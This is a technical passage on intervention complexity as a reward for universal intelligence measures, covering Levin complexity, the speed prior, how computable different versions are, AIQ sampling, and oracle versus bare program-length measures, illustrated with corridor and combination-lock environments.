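| Resource | End of the corridor | Jamming lock | Lock with a tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,000 | 101 | 101 |
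| Execution time, in steps | about 1,000 | about 101 | about 101 |
| Program length, in bits | about 10 | about 100 | about 0 |
| Program length plus log of time | about 20 | about 107 | about 100 |

### Levin's compromise and the speed prior

The last row uses a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin. The Levin complexity of a string x is

Kt(x) = min { length of p + log₂ t(p, x) }

where p is a program that produces x and t(p, x) is the number of steps it takes. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. Applied to interventions, this gives about 10 + 10 = 20 for the corridor and 100 + 7 = 107 for the jamming lock.

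*From Grind to Grasp* shows why the exchange rate is attractive, using a search like the one for the tested lock's code. A program that already contains the first λ bits of the code has to try up to 2^(100−λ) continuations. With no bits it needs up to 2¹⁰⁰ tests, with 60 bits up to 2⁴⁰, and with all 100 bits only one. Length plus the logarithm of time is 100 in every case, so the lock counts as equally hard whether a program stores the code or searches for it.

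Levin complexity also approximates, on a logarithmic scale, how long a blind search would take to find the intervention. Levin's search method runs all programs side by side and gives each a share of the time proportional to 2^(−length). A program of length n that needs t steps therefore finishes after about 2ⁿ × t steps in total, and the logarithm of this number is n + log₂ t. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* handles chance by adding a term for the repetitions needed to verify a policy. With the jamming lock, a blind search would need a fresh lock after each mistake.

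Levin's formula is the most plausible of these resources as a measure of difficulty, but it still assigns about 10,000 to a random arrangement of dust. The relative weight of length and time is also a choice. Schaul, Togelius and Schmidhuber (2011), in *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, point out that the formula weights length exponentially more heavily than time and that many other trade-offs are possible. One could instead count each bit as a fixed number of actions, b. The corridor's difficulty is then 1,000 + 10b and the jamming lock's is 101 + 100b, so the lock is harder only if b is more than about ten.

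Schmidhuber's speed prior turns the compromise into a probability distribution. The usual simplicity prior gives each string the sum of 2^(−length) over all programs that print it, however slow. The speed prior is defined by an algorithm that runs programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length n ≤ i gets 2^(i−n) steps, so in phase 5 a one-bit program gets 16 steps and a five-bit program gets one. A program prints x by phase i exactly when its length plus the logarithm of its running time is at most i, and later phases get less weight.

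Filan and colleagues proposed a simpler variant:

S(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p) / t(p, x), where p runs over the programs that print x

If two programs have the same length but one takes 8 steps and the other 8,000, the faster one contributes a thousand times as much. Schmidhuber's original speed prior has the same form, up to a constant factor, but applies the length penalty twice. Filan and colleagues proved that under their variant, all strings that no program can compute within t steps have a combined probability of at most 1/t.

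Legg and Hutter expected in 2006 that more tractable measures of complexity would lead to practical tests, and Schaul and colleagues suggested restating Υ with the speed prior. That would change the weights of the environments but not what earns a reward within them. The speed prior gives less weight to environments that take long to simulate. IC uses the same formula to nearly the opposite effect, since it gives more reward for outcomes that take long to bring about.

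A measure can also penalize agents for their own computing time. Schaul and colleagues warn against dividing an agent's reward by the resources it uses, because "hyperactive" agents could then score well by acting randomly at very high speed. IC avoids this problem because it uses the resources required by the best intervention instead of those the agent used.

### Whether choosing a resource means choosing a goal

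McCane describes the result as "a family of canonical rewards indexed by resource bias". The case for this can be set out in three steps:

1. Once somebody has chosen ρ, the environment's dynamics determine the reward.
2. ρ says what an intervention costs, not which outcomes are good.
3. So nobody has to supply a goal from outside.

The first step already requires agreement on what counts as an outcome and how to rescale the reward. It also requires limits on ρ, because otherwise the family would contain every positive reward for the outcomes of a deterministic environment. For any such reward, if ρ assigns each program the reward for the outcome it brings about, IC equals that reward. The family would then include even a reward for opening medicine cabinets, and calling it canonical would mean nothing.

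It is sensible to require that ρ apply the same rule in every environment, without using the outcome. The four resources meet this requirement once their conventions are fixed. The restriction is real, since nobody can use a count of actions to favour medicine cabinets in particular.

The main objection is that choosing ρ brings back the choice McCane wanted to remove. A defender can use the second step to reply that ρ only measures how much of the resource each outcome requires, without setting a goal. But achievement preference ranks the outcomes that require the most of the resource as best, so ρ and achievement preference together do set a goal.

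For example, a building has two doors, one leading to the corridor and the other to the jamming lock. Each door shuts permanently behind whoever goes through it. Dan and Erin both know the building, including the code. Dan walks to the end of the corridor, and Erin opens the lock.

| Resource | Dan's outcome | Erin's outcome | Who scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1,001 | 102 | Dan |
| Program length, plus a constant | about 10 bits | about 100 bits | Erin |

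Rescaling can't explain the disagreement, because every strictly increasing function of IC preserves the order of these two outcomes. The agents also have the same knowledge. If Dan and Erin both wanted the highest score, they would go to the corridor under the first resource and open the lock under the second, so choosing ρ in this building amounts to choosing a goal.

The reply is right that choosing ρ is a much smaller decision than choosing a separate reward for every environment, since somebody makes it once, without knowing which environments will come up. But McCane's claim that the framework needs no external normative input is true only after ρ has been chosen. The purpose of a test may determine the choice, for example if a robot runs on a battery and its owner cares about energy, but that purpose is itself an external input.

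One could avoid choosing a resource by calling one outcome harder than another only if it takes more of every resource. The end of the corridor and the open lock could not then be ranked against each other, and neither Dan nor Erin would beat the other.

### Complexity and the interpreter

Bennett (2024) raises a further problem for program length in *Is Complexity an Illusion?*, arguing that complexity belongs to the way a system describes the world and not to the world itself. In his formalism, a fact is the set of environment states in which it holds. A vocabulary is the set of facts a system can express directly, and a statement combines facts from the vocabulary. The fewer facts a statement uses, the simpler it is.

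One of Bennett's examples has the facts a = {1, 2, 4} and b = {1, 3, 4}. A system with only these two facts has to use both to say that the environment is in state 1 or state 4. If we add the fact c = {1, 4} to its vocabulary, it needs only c. Bennett proves that when the vocabulary contains every possible fact, every statement is equivalent to a single fact, so all behaviours are equally simple. Differences in complexity appear only when an interpreter, such as a programming language or a piece of hardware, can express some facts directly and not others. An interpreter with a word for "the right combination" would make opening the lock a simple behaviour.

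This doesn't fully carry over to IC measured by program length. A universal machine has only 2ⁿ programs of n bits, so it can give short programs to a few favoured outcomes but not to all of them. As Schaul and colleagues note in discussing weights for environments, there is no uniform probability distribution over the integers, so some descriptions have to be favoured. Bennett's theorem therefore doesn't show that all outcomes have the same IC on a real reference machine, but it does support the weaker point that which outcomes have low IC depends on the machine.

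Bennett also argues that interpreters are goal directed, because people design programming languages for a purpose and evolution shapes organisms to represent what helps them adapt. The argument is brief and partly speculative, but it bears on the reply that ρ defines a cost and not a goal. If program length depends on a language that people built to make certain tasks easy to express, their goals affect the cost. The same is true of an action set that an engineer designed for a particular job.

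McCane says that ρ encodes an inductive bias, a built-in preference among hypotheses or solutions. Bennett disputes that simplicity is the best inductive bias. He proposes "weakness" instead, which prefers the policy that rules out the least, and reports that in earlier experiments it improved the rate of generalisation by 110% to 500% over choosing the simplest policy. So program length is not obviously the best choice, even if the aim is only to choose a good inductive bias.

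### What the invariance theorem settles

The invariance theorem partly answers this objection, because it shows that program lengths on two universal machines differ by at most a constant. A lock with n random keys needs a program of about n bits, while a corridor of n steps needs one of about log₂ n bits. This gap grows with n and the constant doesn't, so the lock needs a longer program than the corridor on every universal machine once n is large enough.

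The theorem doesn't settle the case n = 100, or any other particular case. Müller describes a machine rigged much like Hibbard's in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*. It prints a random string of a million bits when given the program "0", and every ordinary program needs one extra bit. If we store the lock's actions in place of the million bits, the program that opens the lock is one bit long, and the program for the corridor is one bit longer than before. The corridor is then harder than the lock by program length, just as it is by actions.

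Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, warn that the constants can vary so much between programming languages that they matter greatly in practice. They look for a set of computing models whose outputs have similar probability distributions, hoping to base a stable definition on them. Müller doubts that any approach can remove the dependence entirely. Some restricted sets of machines do yield a well-defined average, but renaming the outputs gives another set that works equally well, and there is no mathematical reason to prefer the original names. For example, one could swap the lock's code with a string of 100 zeros throughout.

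The theorem also compares only machines, not resources. A program can always list the actions it needs, so with three possible keys the shortest program needs at most about 1.6 bits per action, plus a small overhead. Program length does not limit the number of actions in a similar way. The number one trillion takes 40 bits, so a program of 40 bits plus a constant can walk a corridor of a trillion steps. No constant converts one resource into the other, so the reversal between Dan and Erin is not a side effect of an odd machine.

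For measures that include time, the guarantee is weaker even between machines. If one machine needs the square of another's running time, the logarithm of the time doubles. The Levin complexity of the corridor then rises from about 20 to about 30, and the difference is larger for longer corridors. Computational depth can be even more sensitive. *From Grind to Grasp* shows that a new reference machine can shift the depth's limit on program length by up to a constant. In the search for the tested lock's code, each extra bit of program length halves the work, so a shift of ten bits changes the depth by a factor of about a thousand.

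## Which versions of the measure can be computed

The choice of resource also determines whether an algorithm can calculate the reward. But some obstacles to computing Υ remain no matter which reward we use.

### Three obstacles in the original measure

To calculate an agent's score exactly, we would have to know how much each environment counts, how well the agent does in it, and which programs are environments in E.

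The weights contain K, so an algorithm can produce lower bounds for them without ever showing how close the bounds are.

The agent's value in a single environment can be just as hard to calculate. Suppose an environment runs a program e for one more step each round and gives a reward of 1/2 in the round in which e halts. Each round takes finite time and the total reward never exceeds 1, so the environment is legitimate. Every agent's value there is 1/2 if e halts and 0 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could calculate values in all such environments would solve the halting problem.

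Discounting removes this obstacle. If the reward in round k is multiplied by 2^(−k), all the rounds after the tenth together add less than a thousandth, so ten rounds are enough to calculate the value to that precision. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves more generally that if the discounting and the environment are computable and the environment always responds, then the highest achievable value is computable, and so is a policy that comes within any fixed margin of it.

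The third obstacle is deciding which programs belong in E. Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can determine which programs compute true probability distributions and which stop responding at some point. Take a program that searches for a pair of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) above 1, then above 2, then above 3, and so on, responding to the agent once after each success. It will keep responding forever if there are infinitely many twin primes, but otherwise one of its searches will never end. Whether there are infinitely many is an open problem, so nobody knows whether this program belongs in E.

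Excluding programs that stop printing makes approximation much harder. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* shows this for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence of bits. A weighted mixture of all programs is lower semicomputable, but a mixture of only those that print forever is not even limit computable on some reference machines. The proof uses programs much like the twin-prime search. Program number n prints a fixed opening, then runs an endless series of searches and prints another 0 after each success. It belongs in the mixture only if every search succeeds, and no algorithm can produce guesses about whether this happens that converge to the right answer for every n. A score that covers only environments that never stop responding probably has the same problem.

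The usual solution is to admit environments that may stop, and let the agent keep the reward it has earned by then. If no reward is negative, Υ is then lower semicomputable for any computable policy, because we can run all programs in parallel and each new response we calculate can only add to the score. Υ(π) is the value of π in the universal mixture, an identity that *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) also reports, so general results about values apply to it. For example, Wyeth and Hutter proved that if a utility function on whole histories is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, its expected value is also lower semicomputable, provided that a history that breaks off gets the utility of its worst possible continuation. The highest value any policy can reach is also lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can compute lower bounds for many policies in parallel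 and keep the highest.

If rewards can be negative, we can no longer approximate the score from below, because a penalty found late in the calculation lowers it. If we reverse the sign of every reward, lower bounds become upper bounds. Alexander and Hutter allow rewards of both signs. In a discounted version of their measure, we can approximate the gains and the losses separately from below and subtract the losses from the gains. The result converges to the right score but can rise or fall along the way, so the score is only limit computable.

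| Version of the measure | What an algorithm can produce |
|---|---|
| One known environment that always responds, with discounting | The value to any precision |
| All environments, including those that stop, without negative rewards | Lower bounds that converge |
| The same with discounted rewards of both signs | Guesses that converge |
| Only environments that never stop | On some machines, probably not even guesses that converge |

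Some scores can be computed even though the weights cannot. On a reference machine that treats reward and punishment symmetrically, an agent that ignores its rewards scores exactly 0, and we can show this without calculating any weights.

### Estimating Υ by sampling programs

Legg and Joel Veness built a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They avoided calculating weights by choosing environments at random. If we generate a program by flipping a coin for each bit until the program is complete, a particular program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n). Simple environments then turn up more often, and the estimate is just the agent's average reward over N sampled programs:

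AIQ estimate = (reward in trial 1 + … + reward in trial N) / N

This differs slightly from Υ, because every program that produces an environment adds to that environment's weight, not only the shortest. It also saves a great deal of computation. An earlier test, the C-test, had to run more than two trillion programs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

The reference machine was BF, a minimal programming language with eight symbols that move along a tape and change its contents. The agent's actions went on the input tape, and the environment's program wrote a reward between −100 and 100 on the output tape, followed by an observation. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could involve chance. They also discarded programs that never read input or never wrote output.

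They dealt with the other two obstacles by setting limits. They ran each trial for a fixed number of rounds and did not discount rewards. They also discarded any program that needed more than 1,000 computation steps in any round, even if it would have halted later. About 90% of programs stayed within the step limit.

Most tests used 10,000 samples, and the highest-scoring agents came out in the expected order. In trials of 100,000 rounds, the ranking from lowest to highest was:

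1. an agent that acts at random, with a score of 0
2. one that tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations
3. three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns how good each action is in each situation, from the simplest to one that adjusts its own learning rate
4. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI

In shorter trials all the learning agents scored lower, and MC-AIXI lost its lead because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Letting it use more history seemed to help only up to eight steps, although the margins of error were too wide to be sure.

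Legg and Veness also varied the number of symbols on the tape from 2 to 20, swapped the order of observation and reward, and raised the computation limit, and the ranking stayed qualitatively the same. This is encouraging given Hibbard's rigged machines, but the machines tested were all variants of one language. The environments were quite varied. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, and the shortest were not very interesting, but many of those that reached 30 symbols were incomprehensible to the people who inspected them.

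The margins of error in these tests account for sampling error but not for the effect of the limits. Suppose an agent averages 50 per round on the 90% of programs that stay within the limit. If the remaining 10% would all eventually respond, its average over all programs could be anywhere from 35 to 55, depending on the rewards they would give. Raising the limit made no measurable difference, which suggests that the true effect is much smaller, but no amount of sampling can prove this. AIQ is itself a computable measure, but it only approximates Υ.

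### The separation theorem

McCane's theorem concerns the reward itself. According to McCane, intervention complexity is "computable in polynomial time" when measured in actions, but uncomputable when measured in program length if the program has no oracle. The abstract gives no proofs, so the proofs below are reconstructions.

For actions, the natural method is breadth-first search. It needs a deterministic environment with finitely many states and a table that lists where each action leads from each state:

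1. Label the starting state 0.
2. Look up every action from every state labelled 0, and label each new state 1.
3. Do the same from the states labelled 1, label each new state 2, and continue until a round produces no new states.

Each label is the smallest number of actions needed to reach that state, and any state without a label is unreachable. The search looks up each action from each state at most once, so the number of look-ups is at most the number of states times the number of actions. The corridor has 1,001 states and two actions, so the search needs at most 2,002 look-ups.

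The jamming lock takes even fewer look-ups. It has 101 states for the number of correct binary keys so far (0 to 100), one for "open" and one for "jammed". With three keys to check in each of these 103 states, the search needs at most 309 look-ups, although there are 3¹⁰¹ ways to press 101 keys. The search is fast because all sequences with a wrong key end in the same jammed state, and because the table shows which key is correct at each point.

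Breadth-first search can also be adapted to environments that involve chance, if the agent always sees the current state. For each state, we calculate the best probability of reaching the goal within one action, then use these results to calculate it for two actions, and so on, until the probability reaches the chosen threshold. But this can take many rounds. If a button works with probability 2^(−50) per press, it takes about 800 trillion presses to succeed with probability one half, and the method needs one round per press.

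### What "polynomial time" leaves out

The search runs in time polynomial in the number of states, but a short description can produce a very large number of states. For example, a panel might have 50 switches, all off at the start. The agent can always flip switch 1. It can flip any other switch only if the switch just before it is on and all switches before that one are off. The goal is to have only switch 50 on.

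With one switch this takes one action, and each further switch doubles the number of actions and adds one. With three switches, for example, the agent takes 3 actions to reach the state where only switch 2 is on, 1 to flip switch 3, and 3 to undo the earlier work, for a total of 7. With 50 switches it takes 2⁵⁰ − 1 actions, or about a quadrillion. The rules fit in three sentences, but a breadth-first search would have to label about that many states.

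This puzzle has a simple formula, so we can skip the search, but nobody knows of such a shortcut in general. Given a compact description of the states and actions, deciding whether a goal is reachable is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the length of the description, and that it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved in polynomial memory. Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time solution, though nobody has proved it.

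Hidden states make planning harder still. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* cites results for environments that involve chance. When the agent sees the state, planning takes polynomial time in the size of the table. When it sees only part of the state, deciding whether some policy exceeds a given expected reward can be PSPACE-complete, and planning without a limit on the number of steps is undecidable.

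The environments in Υ are programs, and Υ gives the most weight to the short ones. An environment with a short program can have an astronomical number of states, or infinitely many. The polynomial-time result is correct for environments given as a table of states, but it doesn't make IC easy to calculate in the setting for which McCane proposes it.

### Infinite environments

With infinitely many states, breadth-first search may never finish. Suppose an environment contains a simulated computer running a program e. Each press of a "step" button advances the simulation by one step, and a lamp lights up if e halts. The IC of lighting the lamp is the number of steps e takes to halt, or infinity if it never halts. An algorithm that computed this IC for every e would solve the halting problem.

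The environment itself is computable, since it has a finite program and responds to each press in finite time. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* makes the same point about an interpreter, which has finite code even though no algorithm can decide which programs it halts on. So besides asking whether an environment is computable, we have to ask which fact about it we want to compute.

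A more modest question does have a computable answer: is the IC of an outcome at most c? We can try every sequence of up to c actions, simulate the environment's response to each, and check whether the outcome occurs. With two actions and c = 10, there are 2,047 sequences, including the empty one. This works in every environment that meets three conditions:

- It is deterministic.
- It responds to each action in finite time.
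- We can check in finite time whether the outcome has occurred.

"The lamp is on" is checkable, while "the lamp will stay off forever" is not.

The answer to this question is enough to calculate 2^(−IC) to any precision. To calculate it to within 1/1,000, we check whether the IC is at most 10. If it is, the search finds the exact value. If it isn't, 2^(−IC) is less than 1/1,000, and we can answer 0 without knowing whether the lamp will ever light up. Since harder outcomes should earn more, the reward would be 1 − 2^(−IC), which is just as easy to calculate.

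We can compute the exact IC of an outcome once the agent has brought it about. If an agent lights the lamp after 5,000 actions, the IC of that outcome is at most 5,000, so a finite search will find the exact value, though the search may be far too long to carry out. We can therefore in principle work out the reward for what an agent has achieved, even though the halting problem prevents anyone from listing the IC of every outcome in advance.

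When outcomes depend on chance, we can still decide whether some plan of at most c actions reaches a probability threshold of one half, provided that the probabilities are fractions we can calculate exactly. If we can only approximate them, no algorithm can decide every case, because an approximation, however close, can't distinguish a probability of exactly one half from a very slightly lower one.

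### Why bare program length is uncomputable

The jamming lock also gives a short proof of the other half of the theorem. For any string x of binary digits, consider the lock whose combination is x. Assume that its display looks the same after every correct key. The shortest program that opens this lock is about as long as the shortest program that prints x, for two reasons:

- Any program that prints x becomes a program that opens the lock if we add a few instructions to press the keys that it prints, followed by "open". The IC of the open lock is therefore at most K(x) plus a constant.
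- Any program that opens the lock becomes a program that prints x if we run it without a lock. Each time it presses a key, we record the key and show it the display for a correct one. K(x) is therefore at most the IC plus a constant.

The extra instructions are the same for every combination, so there is a constant c such that

|IC(open lock with combination x) − K(x)| ≤ c for every string x

An algorithm for program-length IC would thus give K to within c bits. The argument that K is uncomputable also rules out approximating it this closely. If an algorithm could always estimate K to within c bits, a short program could use it to find and print a string whose estimated complexity exceeds N + c. The string's true complexity would then exceed N, but for large N the program that prints it is far shorter than N bits, which is a contradiction. Program-length IC is therefore uncomputable.

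For any single lock, IC is a whole number, so some program prints it, but the proof shows that no one algorithm works for all locks. Each of these locks has finitely many states, so the difficulty doesn't come from infinite environments. A lock with n binary keys has n + 3 states, and breadth-first search finds its IC in actions after at most 3(n + 3) look-ups. The separation between the two resources therefore holds on the same environments, where IC is computable in actions but not in the other resource.

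We can still approximate program-length IC from above, as we can K, by running all programs in parallel, each with its own copy of the lock. But an agent that opened a lock would receive a provisional reward that the evaluator might have to reduce at any time. The weights in Υ, by contrast, can only rise as the calculation continues. If every environment lasts a fixed number of steps and total rewards are at most 1, combining these rewards and weights gives a limit computable score, whose successive approximations may rise or fall.

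A single hint would make IC computable for all locks up to a given size. Milovanov's hint is the last string a machine discovers when it lists all strings of complexity at most n. By the time this string appears, every sufficiently short program that will ever halt has done so. If n is large enough, we can therefore find the complexity of any string shorter than about n/2 by running all candidate programs until the hint appears and ignoring any that are still running. But no algorithm can find the hint for every n, since it would have to know when the list was complete.

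### What decides whether a resource works

In these examples, whether we can compute 2^(−IC) depends on whether we can decide if an outcome costs at most c. If we can decide this, we can find the cost of any outcome that an agent has achieved by trying c = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and we can calculate 2^(−IC) to any precision for all outcomes. The converse also holds when costs are whole numbers, because knowing 2^(−IC) precisely enough tells us whether it is at least 2^(−c), and hence whether the IC is at most c.

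Two conditions are sufficient. There must be only finitely many interventions to consider for each c, and we must be able to test each of them in finite time. In deterministic environments with checkable outcomes, the resources compare as follows:

| Resource | Finitely many interventions to consider? | Can we test each one? | Can we decide "at most c"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
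| Execution time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Program length | Yes | Not always | Not for all environments |
| Program length plus log of time | Yes | Yes | Yes |

When execution time is limited to c steps, there are still infinitely many programs, but each can read at most c bits of its code. So we only need to consider the possible values of those bits, and we can stop each run after c steps.

Using program length doesn't give a computable measure, because a limit on length doesn't limit running time. There are only finitely many programs of at most 100 bits, but some of them will run forever without pressing another key. While one of these is running, we can't tell whether it is about to press the right key.

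Levin's measure adds the logarithm of the running time to the length, which makes the question decidable. If length plus log₂ of the time is at most c, a program of n bits may run for at most 2^(c−n) steps. There are at most 2ⁿ programs of that length, so testing all of them takes at most 2^c steps, and testing all lengths from 0 to c takes at most (c + 1) × 2^c. If we ignore constants, Levin's measure is about 20 for the end of the corridor, which means about 22 million steps. For the jamming lock it is about 107, which means more than 10³⁴ steps, or over 10¹⁷ years at a billion steps per second, so the lock's value is computable in principle but not in practice by this method.

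The measure would still be computable if the logarithm were replaced by any other computable penalty on time that grows without bound, however slowly. For example, the penalty could be the logarithm of the logarithm of the time, though the search would then be even longer. Whether a version of IC is computable therefore depends on whether it penalizes time at all.

Energy works like a count of actions if every action uses at least some fixed minimum. If some actions use no energy, the number of interventions to consider can be infinite. When pressing "step" in the simulated computer uses no energy, deciding whether we can light the lamp with zero energy is again the halting problem. The heat formulas for Kolchinsky and Wolpert's two idealised devices don't help either, because both contain K, which is uncomputable.

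### From one environment to all of them

Even if we can compute the reward in each environment, we can't necessarily compute the sum over environments. Suppose a measure covers only corridors, one for each length, and awards 1 for reaching the end. An agent that always walks right earns 1 in every corridor, so we know all of its rewards. Its score is the sum of the weights:

Score = 2^(−K(corridor 1)) + 2^(−K(corridor 2)) + 2^(−K(corridor 3)) + …

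This number is uncomputable. If we could calculate it, we could raise our lower bounds on the individual weights until they added up to within a millionth of the total. No weight could then be more than a millionth above its lower bound. By repeating this with smaller margins, we could calculate every weight, and therefore K for every corridor. A corridor's complexity differs from that of its length by at most a constant, so we could then calculate the complexity of every length to within a constant, which is impossible.

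McCane's theorem can't make the completed Legg–Hutter measure computable while the weights use K. The count of actions gives a computable reward, but the evaluator also has to choose computable weights. Legg and Veness's method of sampling programs does this implicitly, once computation is limited. *An architecture for the evaluation of intelligent systems* (2011) describes another version of Υ, with a finite set of environments, a finite number of interactions, and a complexity measure related to Levin's in place of K.

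That version also requires environments to be sensitive to rewards. At every point, the agent must have two possible sequences of actions, within some fixed length, that lead to different total rewards, so it can get stuck for a while but not permanently. This would exclude the jamming lock, the environment that best separates the two resources, because nothing the agent does after trying a wrong key affects its reward.

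### Two results from 2026

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) gives conditions under which an agent's score in an interactive environment is computable:

- There are finitely many actions and observations, and the interaction ends after H steps.
- The agent is a program with a limited number of computation steps per action. If it doesn't answer in time, it takes a default action.
- An algorithm that always halts gives the probability of each next observation as a fraction.
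- Another such algorithm gives the reward for the complete history, also as a fraction.

Under these conditions, we can follow every possible history to the end and average the rewards. The time limit ensures that the agent always acts, and the finite sets and the horizon keep the number of histories finite. With two possible observations and ten steps, there are at most 1,024 histories. With a hundred steps there can be about 10³⁰, so a computable score may again be impossible to calculate in practice. The paper uses the result to extend a theorem about exhaustive search for better programs to agents that interact with an environment. The search has to compare scores, which an algorithm can always do when they are fractions.

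IC measured in actions meets the condition on rewards in a deterministic environment with checkable outcomes. Anything the agent has brought about within H steps has an IC of at most H, so a finite search can find its IC, and the reward IC/(1 + IC) is a rational number. Bare program length doesn't meet the condition, because no algorithm can compute the resulting reward.

The horizon H is essential. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) proves that without one, certain objectives meant to reward exploration cannot be computed. No algorithm can calculate them to arbitrary precision for all policies that choose every action in finite time. The result applies to objectives that meet two conditions. If the paper ranks one policy at least as high as another, the objective must give it at least as high a value, and the objective must give one particular behaviour, R, a strictly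 higher value than another, W. The proof uses just two worlds, both deterministic and computable.

The proof assigns a policy to every program e. Before each action, the policy simulates e for a limited number of steps, so it always acts in finite time. The objective falls in one range if e halts and in another if it doesn't, with a gap between the two ranges. Anyone who could calculate the objective to within a quarter of that gap could tell whether e halts.

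The same kind of construction works for IC, even in the corridor. Suppose an agent paces back and forth near the start, simulating one more step of e before each action, and walks to the end as soon as e halts. The highest IC it reaches is 1,000 if e halts and 1 if it doesn't. No algorithm can calculate this maximum for every e, even though the corridor has only 1,001 states, the agent always acts in finite time, and we know the IC of every position.

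A horizon or discounting makes the score computable, because a walk that begins late enough then counts for little or nothing. However, a discounted objective with computable rewards is computable in the two worlds of *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, so it must either violate the paper's ranking or fail to value R above W. It also brings back the free parameter that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. Without a horizon, it may still be possible to compute increasing lower bounds on the score, as the paper notes for some objectives. This is possible for the agent in the corridor, because the highest IC it has reached so far never decreases.

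## Oracle and bare versions, and what the difference says about learning

McCane's claim that program-length intervention complexity is uncomputable applies only to the version "without oracle access". McCane also claims that the gap between this bare version and the oracle version is "the information-theoretic content of learning". Both claims depend on what the oracle is, but the abstract doesn't define it, and the possible definitions would change program-length intervention complexity in very different ways.

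### What the oracle could be

Suppose the oracle lets a program look up where any action would lead without taking it. One fixed program can then reach any goal it is given in any finite deterministic environment, by finding a route with breadth-first search and following it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) analyses this search for a network of N points, where each oracle query checks whether a link leads from one point to another. The search needs at most N² queries and about 3N bits of memory. For the 103 states of the jamming lock, that is at most 10,609 queries and a little over 300 bits. To open the lock, the program would also have to record which key led to each new state, which adds a few instructions.

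Opening the jamming lock takes about 100 bits in the bare version, because the program has to contain the code. With the oracle, it takes only a constant number of bits, because the same search program works for every lock.

This assumes that the program is given the goal and doesn't have to specify it. "Open" is a short description, but a random arrangement of 10,000 dust specks takes about 10,000 bits to specify, and knowing how the tray works doesn't shorten that description. For a fair comparison, both versions should be given the goal. But then every reachable goal in a finite environment has an oracle IC no greater than the length of the search program. We can compute oracle IC to within a constant, but only because it hardly varies. It would be nearly useless as a reward, since opening the lock would earn about as much as taking one step along the corridor.

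If the evaluator has a halting oracle, the bare version becomes computable, just as K does. Opening the jamming lock still takes about 100 bits, because the evaluator's oracle doesn't help the program that has to open it.

Giving that program the halting oracle wouldn't help much either, because the oracle's answers don't depend on which code the builder chose. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) shows that most strings remain incompressible whatever fixed information the programs receive. So even with the oracle, at least 99.9% of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible codes need programs of about 90 bits or more, up to a constant.

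McCane also uses the term "oracle optimum", which most naturally means the best result that someone who knows the environment could achieve. It is a standard for judging agents rather than something a program consults, so it leaves IC unchanged.

Researchers also use "oracle" in other ways. In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster use it for a subroutine that solves a regression problem (predicting a number from data) for a reinforcement learning algorithm. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, an oracle can be a teacher who answers the agent's questions.

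Reading the oracle as access to the dynamics fits McCane's claims best. If it were a halting oracle, the gap between the oracle and bare versions would concern undecidable questions and have little to do with learning about a lock. The rest of the argument here assumes the oracle gives access to the dynamics.

### The gap as mutual information

Exactly one sequence of keys, x, opens the jamming lock. Its bare IC is K(x), up to a constant. Its oracle IC is K(x given μ), where μ is the environment. So

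gap ≈ K(x) − K(x given μ) ≈ 100 − 0 = 100 bits

The difference in the middle is the algorithmic mutual information between x and μ, which is how much knowing the environment shortens the description of the solution. In this case McCane's claim looks right, since a person who doesn't know the code is missing 100 bits.

The equation can fail when there is more than one way to reach the goal. Suppose the builder adds a second panel, and pressing its only button 1,000 times also opens the lock. The shortest bare program now uses that panel and needs about 10 bits for the number 1,000, so the gap drops from 100 bits to about 10. An agent that learned the code would still have learned 100 bits. The gap depends on the solution with the shortest description, which may not be the one the agent learned.

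The gap also can't exceed the complexity of the environment by more than a constant. A bare program can begin with a description of the environment and then do whatever the oracle program does, using its own description in place of the oracle:

bare IC ≤ K(μ) + oracle IC + constant

*The Causal Description Gap* uses the same step to put an upper bound on how much passive observations of a system can shorten a description of what happens when somebody intervenes in it.

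This is awkward for Υ, because an environment with a gap of 100 bits has a complexity of about 100 bits or more, so its weight is at most about 10⁻³⁰, up to a constant factor. There are 2¹⁰⁰ jamming locks with 100 binary keys, but their number doesn't compensate for these small weights, because a deterministic agent can open only one of them. The display looks the same after every correct key, and the first wrong key ends the attempt. The agent's best choice is a simple code, such as all zeros, and for that lock the gap is small.

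### Bits to learn and experience needed

Two more locks with random 100-bit codes show where McCane's claim goes wrong. The resetting lock lets the agent enter any 100 binary keys. When the agent presses "open", the lock opens if the code is right and otherwise resets, without indicating which keys were wrong. The forgiving lock ignores a wrong key and shows that it did.

A short program can open the resetting lock by trying every code in order, and another can open the forgiving lock by trying "0" and then "1" at each position. Neither program contains any part of the lock's code, so bare IC is small for both locks and the gap nearly vanishes.

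| Lock | Gap in program length | Actions needed to find the code |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | About 100 bits | No number of actions is enough |
| Resetting | Close to 0 | Up to about 10³² |
| Forgiving | Close to 0 | At most 201 |

At a billion key presses per second, trying every code on the resetting lock would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ years, while an agent needs only a fraction of a second to open the forgiving lock. Yet the gap between the oracle and bare versions is the same for both locks, and an agent that opens either has learned 100 bits. The gap is largest for the jamming lock, whose code can't be found by experiment without an extremely lucky guess.

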